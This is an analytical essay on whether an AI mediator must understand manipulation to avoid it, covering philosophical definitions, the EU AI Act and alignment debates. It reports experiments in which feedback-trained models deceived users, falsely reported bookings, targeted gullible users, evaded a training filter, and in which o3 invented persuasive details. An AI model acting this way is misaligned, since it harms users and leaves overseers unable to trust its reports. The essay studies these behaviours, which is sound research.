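Marcia Baron takes a position between Noggle's 1996 definition and the view that manipulation requires no intention. She argues that manipulation can consist of "a combination of intent and recklessness". The manipulator intends to get someone to do something and is reckless about how, but doesn't have to be aware of this intention. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan does not consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but the presents seem to be an attempt to do so. If manipulation requires a conscious intention, then Joan isn't manipulative, and young children may not be either.

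In earlier work, Baron described manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how, and how much, someone tries to influence others. People at the opposite extreme withhold useful advice or let a drunk guest drive home. A mediator that never mentioned the drought for fear of influencing anyone would have this opposite vice. Excessive influence isn't always manipulation, though. Someone who keeps offering good arguments to a person who has asked him to stop is trying too hard to influence them, but he isn't manipulating them.

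Baron's view needs some notion of what a machine intends. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) discusses several. On a basic definition by co-author Henry Ashton, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it and benefits from it. Suppose the mediator trained on old negotiations can predict which openings lead to signatures, sees whether the council signs and scores higher when it does. It then intends the signature but not the fear, which it neither observes nor foresees. The mediator therefore doesn't manipulate on Noggle's 1996 definition, but it could on Baron's, because it aims at a signature and nothing restrains how it gets one.

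It is strange to call software reckless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one solution, which is to call an algorithm manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent manipulation. On that view, the designers need to know about manipulation, and could learn about it by testing the system on people, but the system itself might not have to represent manipulation.

Intent is one of four axes that Carroll and colleagues use to compare definitions of manipulation by AI systems:

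- Incentives: a system has an incentive to change people if changing them raises its score in training. This is not enough for manipulation, because the system may never learn to exploit the incentive. Nor is it necessary, because an untrained system could manipulate someone by a fantastically unlikely accident.
- Intent: a system intends a behaviour if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Researchers have no agreed way to measure this. But without it, a definition might include a system that did something covert and harmful only once, while trying out actions at random.
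- Covertness: this is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask them, but people may misunderstand the system, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.
- Harm: one definition counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it. To apply it to changes in people's beliefs or preferences, researchers have to estimate how these would have changed anyway, and then decide which changes were bad.

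Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. When people know about an influence, Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion if those people accept it and coercion if they don't. Mike's guilt trip fits neither description, since Janice might well object to it, but he leaves her free to go to New York.

They also reject the cautious policy of treating all intentional influence as manipulation. A program that chooses mathematics exercises is supposed to change what students believe, and so is a mediator that corrects the councillors' mistake about how often the river runs low.

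### A legal test

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI systems since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. *Article 5* of the Act forbids companies to sell or use AI systems that employ subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion comes from appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulation published in July 2026 added two more prohibitions to the article, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

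The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation applies even when nobody intends to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The word "purposefully" might seem to require an intention, but the words "or the effect" broaden the ban. When the law was still a draft, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed a way to apply "purposefully" to software in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*. They would look for systems that gain reward by aiming at an outcome through a particular action, while the people affected have little awareness of how the system is trying to change them. They would not rely on covertness alone, because guilt trips can be manipulative without being covert.

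The best argument for a test based on effects is that harm can occur without anyone planning it. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, cites a British coroner who found that self-harm material recommended on Instagram and Pinterest had contributed to a teenager's death. A court that had to find an intention to harm her would probably find none in either the software or the people who built it.

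But a test that requires significant harm misses manipulation that does little damage or even benefits its target. The ban would probably not cover AI systems that did what Mike, the politician or the cafeteria manager does. The Act's *Recital 29*, which helps to interpret the ban, also says that common and lawful commercial practices, for example in advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

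In the river example, whether the frightening summary is legal could depend on the water fee. If the fee is fair, the council might sign without thinking and come to no significant harm. If the fee would ruin the town, the same summary could break the law. To comply on its own, the mediator would have to predict whether the summary would lead the council to a decision it would not otherwise have made, and what that decision would cost the town. For this, it would need to know at least as much about the town's budget as about the councillors' fears.

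The law places its duties on the companies that supply and use the mediator, so the mediator itself does not have to make these predictions. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* call for chatbot providers to take proportionate measures before release, which might include safe design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use and more user control. A company with good enough tests and restrictions could meet such a standard even if its system represented nothing about manipulation.

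Harm that builds up slowly is harder to foresee. Krook notes that the Act covers harm that accumulates over time but doubts that it will prevent much of the harm from long relationships with chatbots. A chatbot could worsen someone's depression over months through conversations that each seem insignificant. A safeguard that checked one message at a time might never block anything. Franklin and colleagues see a similar gap in the draft law's focus on behaviour, since a system could change what people want long before it affects what they do.

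### Which definition the argument needs

The definitions disagree about every one of the test cases:

| Definition | Guilt trip | Insincere politician | Cafeteria manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | No | Plausibly |
| Trickery, by the influencer's own standards | No | No | No |
| Pressure | Yes | No | No |
| Indifference to reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, if an AI system did it | Probably not | No | Probably not |

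Some philosophers doubt that any definition can cover every case. But to decide whether a mediator has to model manipulation, we can ask more narrowly what it would need to know to leave the councillors' judgment intact. Definitions that require an intention are of little use here, because a mediator without that intention could still frighten the council. The AI Act's test is also of little use, because it would allow the mediator to cloud the council's judgment as long as the fee was fair.

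In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk offers a way to keep premise 1 even if manipulation requires an intention. He distinguishes acting manipulatively from being manipulated, and argues that people's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. Technology can create or enable injustice, so it can leave people manipulated even if nobody intended it. Someone could reject his appeal to injustice and keep the distinction. Premise 1 would then be about what happens to the council, whatever the mediator's aims.

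The choice of definition also affects premise 4, which holds that the knowledge needed to avoid manipulation is enough to manipulate. Knowing not to nag hardly helps a dishonest mediator. Knowing which influences people fail to notice, or how far a sentence will push their fear beyond what the facts justify, helps a great deal. Knowing how to help the councillors see their reasons falls in between, because it would help a dishonest mediator persuade them to accept a fair agreement, but would help much less with one they have good reason to refuse.

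## Whether there is a stable distinction for an AI to learn

Premise 3 assumes that the mediator has something definite to represent. Philosophers draw the line between manipulation and other influence in different places, but an AI with a good enough model of people might still find a useful distinction. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts it. In his essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (11 May 2026), he argues that people tell good counsel from manipulation using a mistaken picture of the mind. An AI with a more accurate picture might find little use for the distinction.

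Byrnes is writing about future AI that works like a human brain, and he declines to say whether his conclusions apply to language models. He would like such an AI to have two desires, one for people to feel good and one to respect their preferences and norms. An AI with only the first desire might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. He worries that an AI with both would slowly change people's preferences and norms until they no longer constrained it. He therefore wants a definition of manipulation that holds up even when a very capable system could gain by exploiting a gap in it. He calls this a "True Name", a term he takes from the researcher John Wentworth.

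### Free will and the button

According to Byrnes, when people explain an action, they picture a self whose wants have no outside cause. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the action to Bob's will and think of Ahmed as his instrument. Any outside explanation of a choice seems to make it less the person's own. For example, someone who learns that a hormone from his empty stomach is making him want food may feel a little like a puppet.

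But every choice has outside causes. The councillors' vote depends on the drought, on their upbringing and on whichever summary the mediator sends. If a vote is free only when nothing outside the councillors caused it, the mediator manipulates them by sending either summary. Byrnes adds that people tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't.

One reader objected that deception can be defined without such a picture. A tells H something false, H believes it, and H's resulting action serves A's preferences instead of H's own. Byrnes answered that he raised free will to make it less obvious that a definition of manipulation exists, not to prove that one is impossible. "Sock" clearly refers to something real even without a definition, but he thinks "manipulation" might not. His case therefore depends largely on whether the candidate definitions fail. The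 reader's account of deception also doesn't cover the frightening summary, which contains nothing false.

### When the AI can predict the vote

Byrnes thinks the distinction becomes less meaningful as an AI gets better at predicting people. Someone balancing a pile of rocks doesn't think of leaving the decision to the rocks, and Byrnes suspects that AI systems will see people in a similar way as they become more competent. If the mediator can predict how the council would vote after each possible summary, sending a summary looks like choosing the vote.

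But the councillors can be predictable without being easy to manipulate. If they would reject an unfair fee after any accurate summary, even a mediator who predicts the rejection perfectly can't prevent it by rearranging true sentences. The hard case is a council whose vote depends on which sentence comes first, because the mediator has to pick an order and none is neutral.

Byrnes also considers whether a mistaken concept could be good enough. The moon seems to follow him when he walks at night, but he could work at NASA despite this illusion, because he would calculate the moon's path with physics. He finds this a bad sign for AI, because a system planning what to say would use its accurate model of people, while its concept of manipulation would belong to an intuitive model it no longer used for planning.

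His other worry is relabelling. People who learn to influence others usually call it inspiration or leadership, and the books they buy describe it as winning friends. An AI that wanted to avoid manipulation but also had some other goal could do the same, shifting people's norms a little at a time and counting each step as helpful advice. But this requires a competing goal. A mediator that gained nothing from a signature would have no reason to relabel anything, so the worry is at least as much about the mediator's disposition as about the concept of manipulation.

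### What people would otherwise have wanted

Byrnes reviews several ways to define the distinction besides making an AI indifferent to what people end up wanting. One comes from Max Harms, who works on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. In 2024 he proposed comparing a person's values after the AI acts with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalizing the AI for any difference. Harms called this a stopgap and admitted that it would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy. He has also accepted that it could keep an AI from protecting people. If a swindler would have changed someone's values had the AI done nothing, the AI would lose points for preventing that change.

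Byrnes at first objected that plain facts would also count against the AI, since they change what people want. Harms replied that facts usually change people's plans, not their values. When he learned that an accident had closed the road he meant to take home through a small town, he took a detour, but he still wanted to get home. An AI under his rule could tell him that a shop is closed, but it could not tell him intense stories about pigs suffering to make him care more about pigs. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated the problem, but said he had no idea how to train a brain-like AI to follow such an abstract rule.

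Harms's distinction keeps ordinary information from counting as manipulation, but it doesn't help much in the river case. The frightening summary need not change what the councillors value. They still want safe water at a fair price after reading it, but it changes their plan by directing their attention to the drought. A lie about a closed shop also changes only a plan. The rule would need a standard of honesty to identify the lie as manipulation, and something further to identify the summary.

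A different baseline is what the person would conclude after unlimited time to reflect in good conditions. The AI gives counsel if it moves people towards that conclusion and manipulates them if it moves them away. Byrnes considers this worth exploring but asks whether such reflection has a definite result, and whether someone with infinite time might go mad. The standard is easier to apply if the time is limited. With a month and all the river records, the councillors would probably agree that the water runs short one summer in ten. It is less certain that they would agree on how much to pay to avoid two frightening weeks. The standard also ignores methods, so a lie would count as counsel if it led the council to the conclusion it would have reached on reflection.

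In the same discussion, another researcher, Abram Demski, suggested asking which changes of mind people regard as legitimate. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would want more after trying it, because they don't trust the process that would produce that desire. Byrnes agreed that "legitimate" is probably a better word than "non-manipulative", but thought it referred to the same complicated mixture of human desires.

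Choosing whose judgment counts is difficult even in a simple mathematical model. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, whom an AI can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure at +100. An AI that adds up his ratings as he gives them will always expose him if it has more than two steps. An AI that uses his initial ratings throughout will leave him alone if he starts out uninterested, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep exposing him to conspiracy theories forever.

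They compared eight such objectives and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI would often do nothing. They also observed that the same mathematics can describe influence that seems good. Bob's numbers, for example, could describe a child who hates her first piano lesson and loves the rest. So the mathematics of how preferences change may not show whether an influence is legitimate unless someone adds a judgment about what is being influenced, such as belief in conspiracy theories or enjoyment of piano lessons.

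Limiting an AI's impact on the world avoids that judgment, but Byrnes points out that good advice can have an enormous impact. The mediator would change all of the two councils' plans by telling them that the dam was cracked, while a slightly frightening summary might raise the fee by only a few coins.

### True facts in a chosen order

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion by thinking about good explanations. An expert helps a less knowledgeable listener understand by simplifying, leaving things out and choosing what to emphasise, and a clever manipulator uses the same techniques. Requiring the whole truth would not separate them, because a manipulator can tell the whole truth in an order that misleads. Armstrong concluded that the difference seems to be whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better.

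This fits the two river summaries, which contain the same facts. But Armstrong himself noticed a problem with it. Developers who reward an AI for producing understanding give it a particular state of mind to aim for, and manipulators also aim to produce particular states of mind. One reader replied that teachers try to produce understanding every day and measure it well enough.

Better understanding may still not be enough, as another reply to Armstrong showed with an example that can be adapted to the river. Suppose the council thinks that offer A is worth 1 million and offer B is worth 2 million, when their true values are 500,000 and about 670,000. If the mediator corrects only the figure for B, it says nothing false and the council's beliefs become more accurate, but the council now prefers A, the worse offer. To rule this out, the standard has to concern what the council understands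 about its choice, including how the offers compare.

Armstrong did not think the situation was hopeless. He saw no general boundary between explanation and manipulation, but he did see a difference between explanation and extreme manipulation. He also thought that developers could ban particular practices, and that an AI whose values were closer to people's own would have less reason to manipulate them.

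### Minds made of cooperating parts

Wentworth gives a different reason to expect a workable concept to exist. A capable mind solves a large problem by dividing it into smaller ones and assigning each to a part of itself. One part could often make faster progress by overwriting another part's goal and recruiting it, but if the parts did this constantly, the mind could not carry out a complicated plan. So every capable mind must have some way for its parts to work together without manipulating each other, and Wentworth guesses that different minds would arrive at much the same solution. He admits that the argument doesn't identify the solution.

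Byrnes replied that human minds don't have such separate parts. Someone with ten minutes to dry a wool sweater doesn't shrink it in a hot dryer, because he still has in mind that he wants to look nice. Wentworth answered that people often do lose sight of the larger goal. Another participant said that he might set a reminder to buy food, but never seriously considers making himself vomit so that he will be hungrier and buy more. Something keeps him from planning to treat his later self that way, whether or not his mind has parts.

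Even if Wentworth is right about minds, his solution may not transfer to the river case. The parts of one mind serve a common goal, which determines what interference is harmful. But the two towns disagree about the goal, and the councillors may still be working out what they want. Byrnes makes a related point about an AI that wants only paperclips, which can protect itself from manipulation just by continuing to want them. People who object to manipulation, however, are often trying to protect the process by which they discover what they want.

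*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (Wentworth and David Lorell, 2025) suggested an earlier version of the idea, in which an AI has no ultimate goals of its own and avoids interfering with subgoals that are useful for almost any purpose. Such a mediator might leave the downstream town's money and water alone, but it isn't clear that it would avoid interfering with how the councillors weigh one against the other.

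### Learning from people's judgments

An AI could learn which conversations people consider good or bad without using a definition of manipulation. Byrnes expects people who work on language models to see this as the obvious solution. He objects that an AI with other goals could gradually change the judgments it was supposed to follow.

How well people agree about manipulation gives some idea of what such a system would learn. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five college students judged whether dialogues contained mental manipulation. Their agreement was 0.43 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. They found shaming easier to label than feigned innocence. *CLAIM* (2025) reports agreement of 0.41 on a comparable scale about which manipulative techniques appeared in courtroom dialogues. Agreement was lower in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), where pairs of annotators answered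 yes-or-no questions about how one AI agent had influenced another. They gave the same answers 68% of the time, or 0.27 on the chance-corrected scale. On one question, the annotators stopped counting offers to change a proposal once the other agent had rejected it, while the study's AI scorer counted them throughout.

AI judges agree only loosely with these opinions. *CogManip* (2026) compared an AI judge's manipulation scores with human scores for 1,680 dialogues and found a correlation of 0.459, after adjusting for some people giving higher scores than others. Each set of scores therefore accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other, although *CogManip* presents the correlation as strong evidence that the judge is reliable.

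Some disagreement among annotators may come from missing information. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that nudges someone to stand up. The nudge may be helpful if the agent is responding to vital signs that suggest a health risk, but exploitative if it is meant mainly to satisfy an insurer's rules. Annotators who saw only the nudge could not tell which it was, even if they had a clear concept of manipulation.

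These figures show that people share intuitions about manipulation that an AI could learn. They don't refute Byrnes, who doubts that those intuitions are coherent enough to constrain a system looking for ways around them.

For many purposes, a vague concept is enough. Akbulut and colleagues turned a working definition of manipulation into measurable quantities. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) goes further and drops the search for necessary conditions. It treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses and tailoring a message to its target, and assesses how much an action undermines the user's agency. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason: people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways, although nobody has a theory of how to help someone whose preferences change.

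The user could also decide doubtful cases. One participant in the discussion of Byrnes's essay proposed telling an AI not to do anything its user would consider manipulation, and to report borderline cases. An AI that liked pink ponies and planned to emphasise how wonderful they are would have to tell the user, who could forbid it. Another participant replied that an AI that wanted ponies badly enough would look for methods its user didn't consider manipulation, or steer the user away from asking. The first answered that an AI that truly wanted to follow instructions would not do this. They disagreed mostly about what the AI would want, and neither thought a sharper definition would settle the matter.

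### What a fuzzy distinction does to the argument

If Byrnes is right and there is no stable distinction to learn, premise 3 fails. But this wouldn't make it safe to leave knowledge of manipulation out of a mediator that speaks freely. Nobody could say what it would mean for such a mediator to avoid manipulation reliably, so developers would have to restrict what it says or how much people depend on it.

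The evidence better supports a weaker conclusion. Some influence is clearly manipulative, some clearly is not, and some is disputed, and people's judgments are the best available guide to which is which. Premise 3 then holds in a changed form. The mediator has to predict what people would object to if they knew how it had chosen its words, which takes at least as much knowledge of people as applying a precise definition would. "Reliably" also has a weaker meaning, which is avoiding the clear cases of manipulation and having a sensible policy for the disputed ones. For example, the mediator could tell the council that the order of the facts may affect its vote and offer the summary in both orders.

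How much fuzziness is tolerable depends on what the mediator is trying to do. Suppose it writes 100 drafts, ten of which are manipulative. Its learned sense of manipulation catches each of these with 90% probability, independently of the others, and never blocks a harmless draft. If the mediator picks at random from the drafts that pass, it sends a manipulative one about 1% of the time. If it instead picks the draft most likely to win a signature, and the manipulative drafts are the most persuasive, it sends a manipulative one whenever at least one of the ten passes, which is about 65% of the time. The mediator has the same knowledge of manipulation in both cases, but in the second it uses that knowledge only to filter a search for signatures.

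## Evidence that systems can manipulate without modelling it

Training can also search for whatever wins signatures, before the mediator has written to any council. The mediator that learned its opening from old negotiations was an invented example supporting premise 1, that an influence can manipulate even if nothing in its source represents it as manipulative. Experiments with language models provide real examples of manipulation that nobody planned, but it is much harder to show that nothing in those models represented it as manipulative.

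### Manipulation by selection

Developers often improve a language model by collecting ratings of its replies and training it to write more like the ones people approved of. Suppose the river mediator learns this way. Residents approve of its informative opening 50% of the time and its frightening opening 60% of the time, perhaps because the frightening one feels more urgent. At first the mediator uses the frightening opening in one message out of a hundred. After each round, its developers keep only the approved messages and train the mediator to use each opening as often as it appears in them.

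Each round multiplies the odds of the frightening opening by 60/50, or 1.2. After 26 rounds it begins more than half of all messages, and after 50 rounds about 99% of them. Nobody chose this result, and nothing in the calculation represents fear or judgment. Selection can only make existing openings more common, so the mediator has to produce the frightening one occasionally by chance. Language models easily do this because they learned to write from human texts, some of which were meant to frighten readers.

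Selection can also lead a system to target particular people. Suppose instead that most residents approve of the frightening opening only 40% of the time, but one resident in fifty is easily frightened and approves of it 90% of the time. Average approval is then 41%, so a mediator that writes the same message to everyone will drop the frightening opening. But if its messages can depend on what a resident has told it, the odds that it uses the frightening opening shrink by a fifth each round for most residents and grow by 80% for the easily frightened ones. After eight rounds, the easily frightened residents mostly receive the frightening opening and almost nobody else does.

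### Training on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced both effects in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Training then made approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and the cycle repeated.

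The simulated users made four kinds of request. Some told the chatbot, as they might a therapist, that they badly wanted to do something harmful such as taking drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. Others were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. A third group asked political questions and liked it when the chatbot agreed with them. The last group wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and they could not see the error.

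Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The model encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views and left out the dangers of what users were considering. Users in the booking conversations disliked hearing about errors, so replies that mentioned errors became rare. The model instead reported bookings it had not made, or asked whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family changed in similar ways.

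Williams and colleagues then set up the therapy conversations so that only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement. Background notes on these users included hints that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged these users' harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This result did not depend on anyone being described as gullible in the notes. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the trained model scored no worse than the original model.

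Nobody told the model to look for vulnerable users, which fits premise 1. But a model that treats vulnerable users differently must have some information that distinguishes them from other users. A detector would need this kind of information to decide which residents can safely receive the drought answer. So training that rewarded manipulation produced part of the knowledge that premise 3 requires for avoiding manipulation.

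The model may even have represented more than that. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often expressed a willingness to deceive users for their own benefit. This makes it doubtful that the model was only repeating phrases that had earned approval. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces its reply. Williams and colleagues think that training distorted the reasoning so that it justified whatever users had rewarded. The reasoning therefore can't establish whether the model represented its replies as manipulative.

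All the users were simulated, because repeatedly training a model on real people's reactions would have been expensive and possibly unethical. Williams and colleagues point out that only a small minority of real users would have to reward harmful replies for the same thing to happen. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about factual and programming questions.

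### Selection around a filter

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, one of which was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three quarters of the total. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the safeguard had worked.

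They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and discard harmful ones before training. This often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead talked users out of making them. The filter had removed the lies, so training favoured a subtler method that the filter usually missed. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter flagged most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to write them from the borderline cases that got through.

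A detector used in training therefore has the same weakness as one that screens a mediator's drafts while the mediator searches for a version people will sign. In both cases, the search finds outputs that the detector wrongly passes. The alternative to filtering outputs is to change the objective so that it no longer rewards approval.

### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025) later tested selection in markets and politics in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to advertise products, campaign for political candidates and write social media posts about the news. For each subject, a model wrote two messages, GPT-4o-mini played twenty people choosing between them, and training reinforced the winner. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

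El and Zou looked for five kinds of harmful content, such as false claims about products. In nine of the ten combinations of model and harm, GPT-4o flagged more messages after training than before. For example, the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.0%. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to 6.6%.

A second training method also taught the models to predict what each simulated person would think of the messages. On average, harmful content rose about as much with this extra training as without it. This is the study's most interesting result for premise 1, because rewarding the winning messages was enough to increase harmful content, even without training in what the audience thought. However, both models must have learned something about people's reactions earlier.

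But selection for success does not explain all of these results. The share of Qwen's sales pitches with false or misleading claims rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, yet the trained model won only 50.1% of its contests with the untrained one. Llama's posts won 52.8% of theirs with less disinformation than before. So messages did not always win because they were dishonest, and some of the increase in dishonesty may have been a side effect of training. At least in advertising, the success with simulated audiences carried over to real people, who preferred a trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

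### A game with three proposals

Selection explains how manipulation can arise without planning, but persuading someone might still require planning around their mind. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* using o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025 and has since replaced. Their term "planning theory of mind" means using an understanding of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour to work out how to change what someone does.

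In the game, a persuader tries to win a target over to one of three proposals. In one version the proposals are AI policies, and each one raises, lowers or leaves unchanged the speed of AI development, its safety and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine of these effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. Two of the missing facts would lead the target to choose the persuader's proposal, but the other two would prevent this by making a third proposal look better.

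Suppose the persuader wants proposal A and the target at first prefers C. The target likes fast development, safety and trust. The persuader can win by revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. But if it also reveals that B speeds up development and raises trust, the target chooses B.

A persuader that tells the whole truth therefore loses. To beat a perfectly rational target, it has to withhold something that would change the target's choice, just as a mediator could mislead the council by correcting its estimate of only one offer. Random disclosure rarely works. If a persuader reveals six facts at random, possibly repeating some, it has about a 22% chance, (7/9)⁶, of avoiding both spoiling facts. If it avoids them, there is a 34% chance that it has revealed both useful ones. The overall chance of success is 7.5%, and revealing more or fewer facts lowers it.

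In one condition, the persuader could see the target's mental states (what the target valued and already knew), and in the other it had to ask or guess.

### A target that only responds to facts

In the first experiment, the target was a program called the "rational bot". GPT-4o labelled each message the bot received, and fixed rules determined the bot's reply. The bot answered questions truthfully, gave no information unless asked, and treated any facts the persuader disclosed as true, but flattery and rhetoric had no effect on it.

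When mental states were revealed, o3 won 65% of its games and human persuaders won 22%. When mental states were hidden, o3 won only 6%, no better than chance, and people won 29%. The human results came from 124 participants in an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), which tested an older OpenAI model, o1-preview. That model won 78% of its games with mental states revealed, but did not reliably beat chance when they were hidden. Some people never won and others won every game they played, so the hidden condition was hard but not impossible.

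The conversations suggest that the model went wrong by asking too little and disclosing too much. When the bot's mental states were hidden, people asked an average of 6.1 questions per game about what it knew or wanted and disclosed 2.5 facts, while the model asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts. In one game, the model spent three messages praising a proposal for speeding up AI development and raising public trust, both of which the bot disliked, before it asked how the bot felt about them.

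### Targets who are people

In the second experiment, Moore and colleagues replaced the bot with people. They assigned each person a set of values and paid a bonus for choosing the best proposal according to those values. In the third experiment, people judged the proposals by their own values, which the researchers had estimated beforehand with a survey.

| Target | o3, states hidden | People, states hidden | o3, states revealed | People, states revealed |
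|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People playing a role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When the targets were human, o3 no longer did worse than human persuaders in the hidden condition, where persuaders weren't told the targets' mental states. Its lead over human persuaders in that condition was not statistically significant in either experiment, but it clearly did better than chance. It also hardly tried to find out what people thought, asking an average of 0.4 questions per game when role-playing targets had hidden mental states.

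To see whether o3 had simply found the right facts, Moore and colleagues worked out how the bot would have responded to the same conversations. In the hidden role-play games, the bot would have accepted o3's proposal 2% of the time, compared with 51% for the people, so something other than carefully chosen facts must explain the difference.

Part of o3's success with role-playing targets has a harmless explanation. When two proposals seemed equally good, the bot kept to its first preference, while people could do the persuader a favour. People also volunteered what they wanted. Across the role-play games, their choice was never worse for them than the bot's would have been, and in 19% of games it was better. The success is therefore evidence of persuasion, but much weaker evidence of manipulation.

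Moore and colleagues also suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding people with information, but their own analysis gives this little support. An experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, which Akbulut and colleagues cite, did find that AI persuasion depended more on how much factual content messages contained than on tailoring them to individuals. But in Moore and colleagues' analysis, the number of facts disclosed did not significantly predict success after accounting for who the persuader was and whether mental states were hidden, and in the role-play experiment longer messages were associated with less success.

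Some of the information was also made up. In one conversation in the third experiment, someone asked how an ocean energy proposal would strengthen marine life. The model described slow, shielded turbines, frames that act as artificial reefs and a 2% share of revenue for restoring kelp and coral. The scenario gave only the general effects of each proposal and none of these details. The person chose o3's proposal. A persuader can invent reassuring details like these while knowing hardly anything about the listener's mind beyond the question they just asked. A program could catch such inventions by comparing each sentence with the scenario, but this check would miss the second river message.

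The 94% in the table is based on only 18 games. Moore and colleagues excluded more than three quarters of o3's games in that condition, mostly because the target's first choice did not match the values estimated from the survey. When they included those games, o3's improvement from hidden to revealed mental states was no longer significant, although its advantage over human persuaders in the revealed condition remained.

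### What failing to ask shows

The title of the 2026 study says that language models persuade without planning theory of mind, but in the text Moore and colleagues claim only that o3 shows no evidence of this ability. They say that its failure against the bot could have other causes. o3 might plan badly over many steps, lose track of what it has learned, or be unused to someone who never volunteers anything, since language models learn mostly from conversations between people who cooperate.

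Labelling errors may also have affected the bot's behaviour. In a check of 74 messages from all three experiments, GPT-4o missed eight of the 34 in which a human rater found a disclosure. A persuader could therefore state the right fact and get no response. The same errors would have hurt human persuaders too, so they probably don't explain the whole gap.

The revealed condition also complicates the paper's title. To win in that condition, o3 had to work out which facts would change the target's choice and which would spoil it, and it succeeded about three times as often as people did. It could predict how a rational listener would respond once it knew what the listener wanted, but it was bad at finding that out. This weakness may offer little protection in the river mediator's case, because councillors usually say openly what they want and fear.

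These experiments therefore support a modest version of premise 1. A system can change people's minds without first working out what they think, and if it uses invented facts to do so, it can also deceive them. The experiments don't show that o3 lacked a model of people, and they didn't test whether it could recognise its own claims as misleading.

### Later models

GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, shows a similar gap between using information about minds and finding that information. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had it predict moves in a repeated game of hide-and-seek, in which both players choose one of two actions at the same time. The seeker wins if the choices match, and otherwise the hider wins. The opponents were programs that updated their "beliefs" about the other player by known rules, so the researchers knew exactly what those beliefs were at every step.

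In a small test of 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 made the best available choice 67% of the time, which rose to 96% when Xie and colleagues gave it the opponent's true beliefs. When the model had to infer those beliefs from past moves, its reports of them were less accurate than answering "fifty-fifty" every time. Asking it to report the beliefs before predicting the next move did not reliably improve its predictions.

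In the same study, Xie and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on good moves against six types of opponent. It then played considerably better against the most sophisticated type, though not against every type, but in a small test its reports of opponents' beliefs were still worse than a constant guess. Hide-and-seek involves no persuasion, and a program's beliefs are much simpler than a councillor's. Still, better results after training do not necessarily mean that a model has learned to track what its opponent believes.

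The work by Slater and colleagues, in which GPT-5 planned what simulated characters would see and beat human participants, does not contradict this, because nothing about those characters was hidden. They went wherever the model sent them and believed what they saw, so the task resembles the revealed condition of the three-proposal game.

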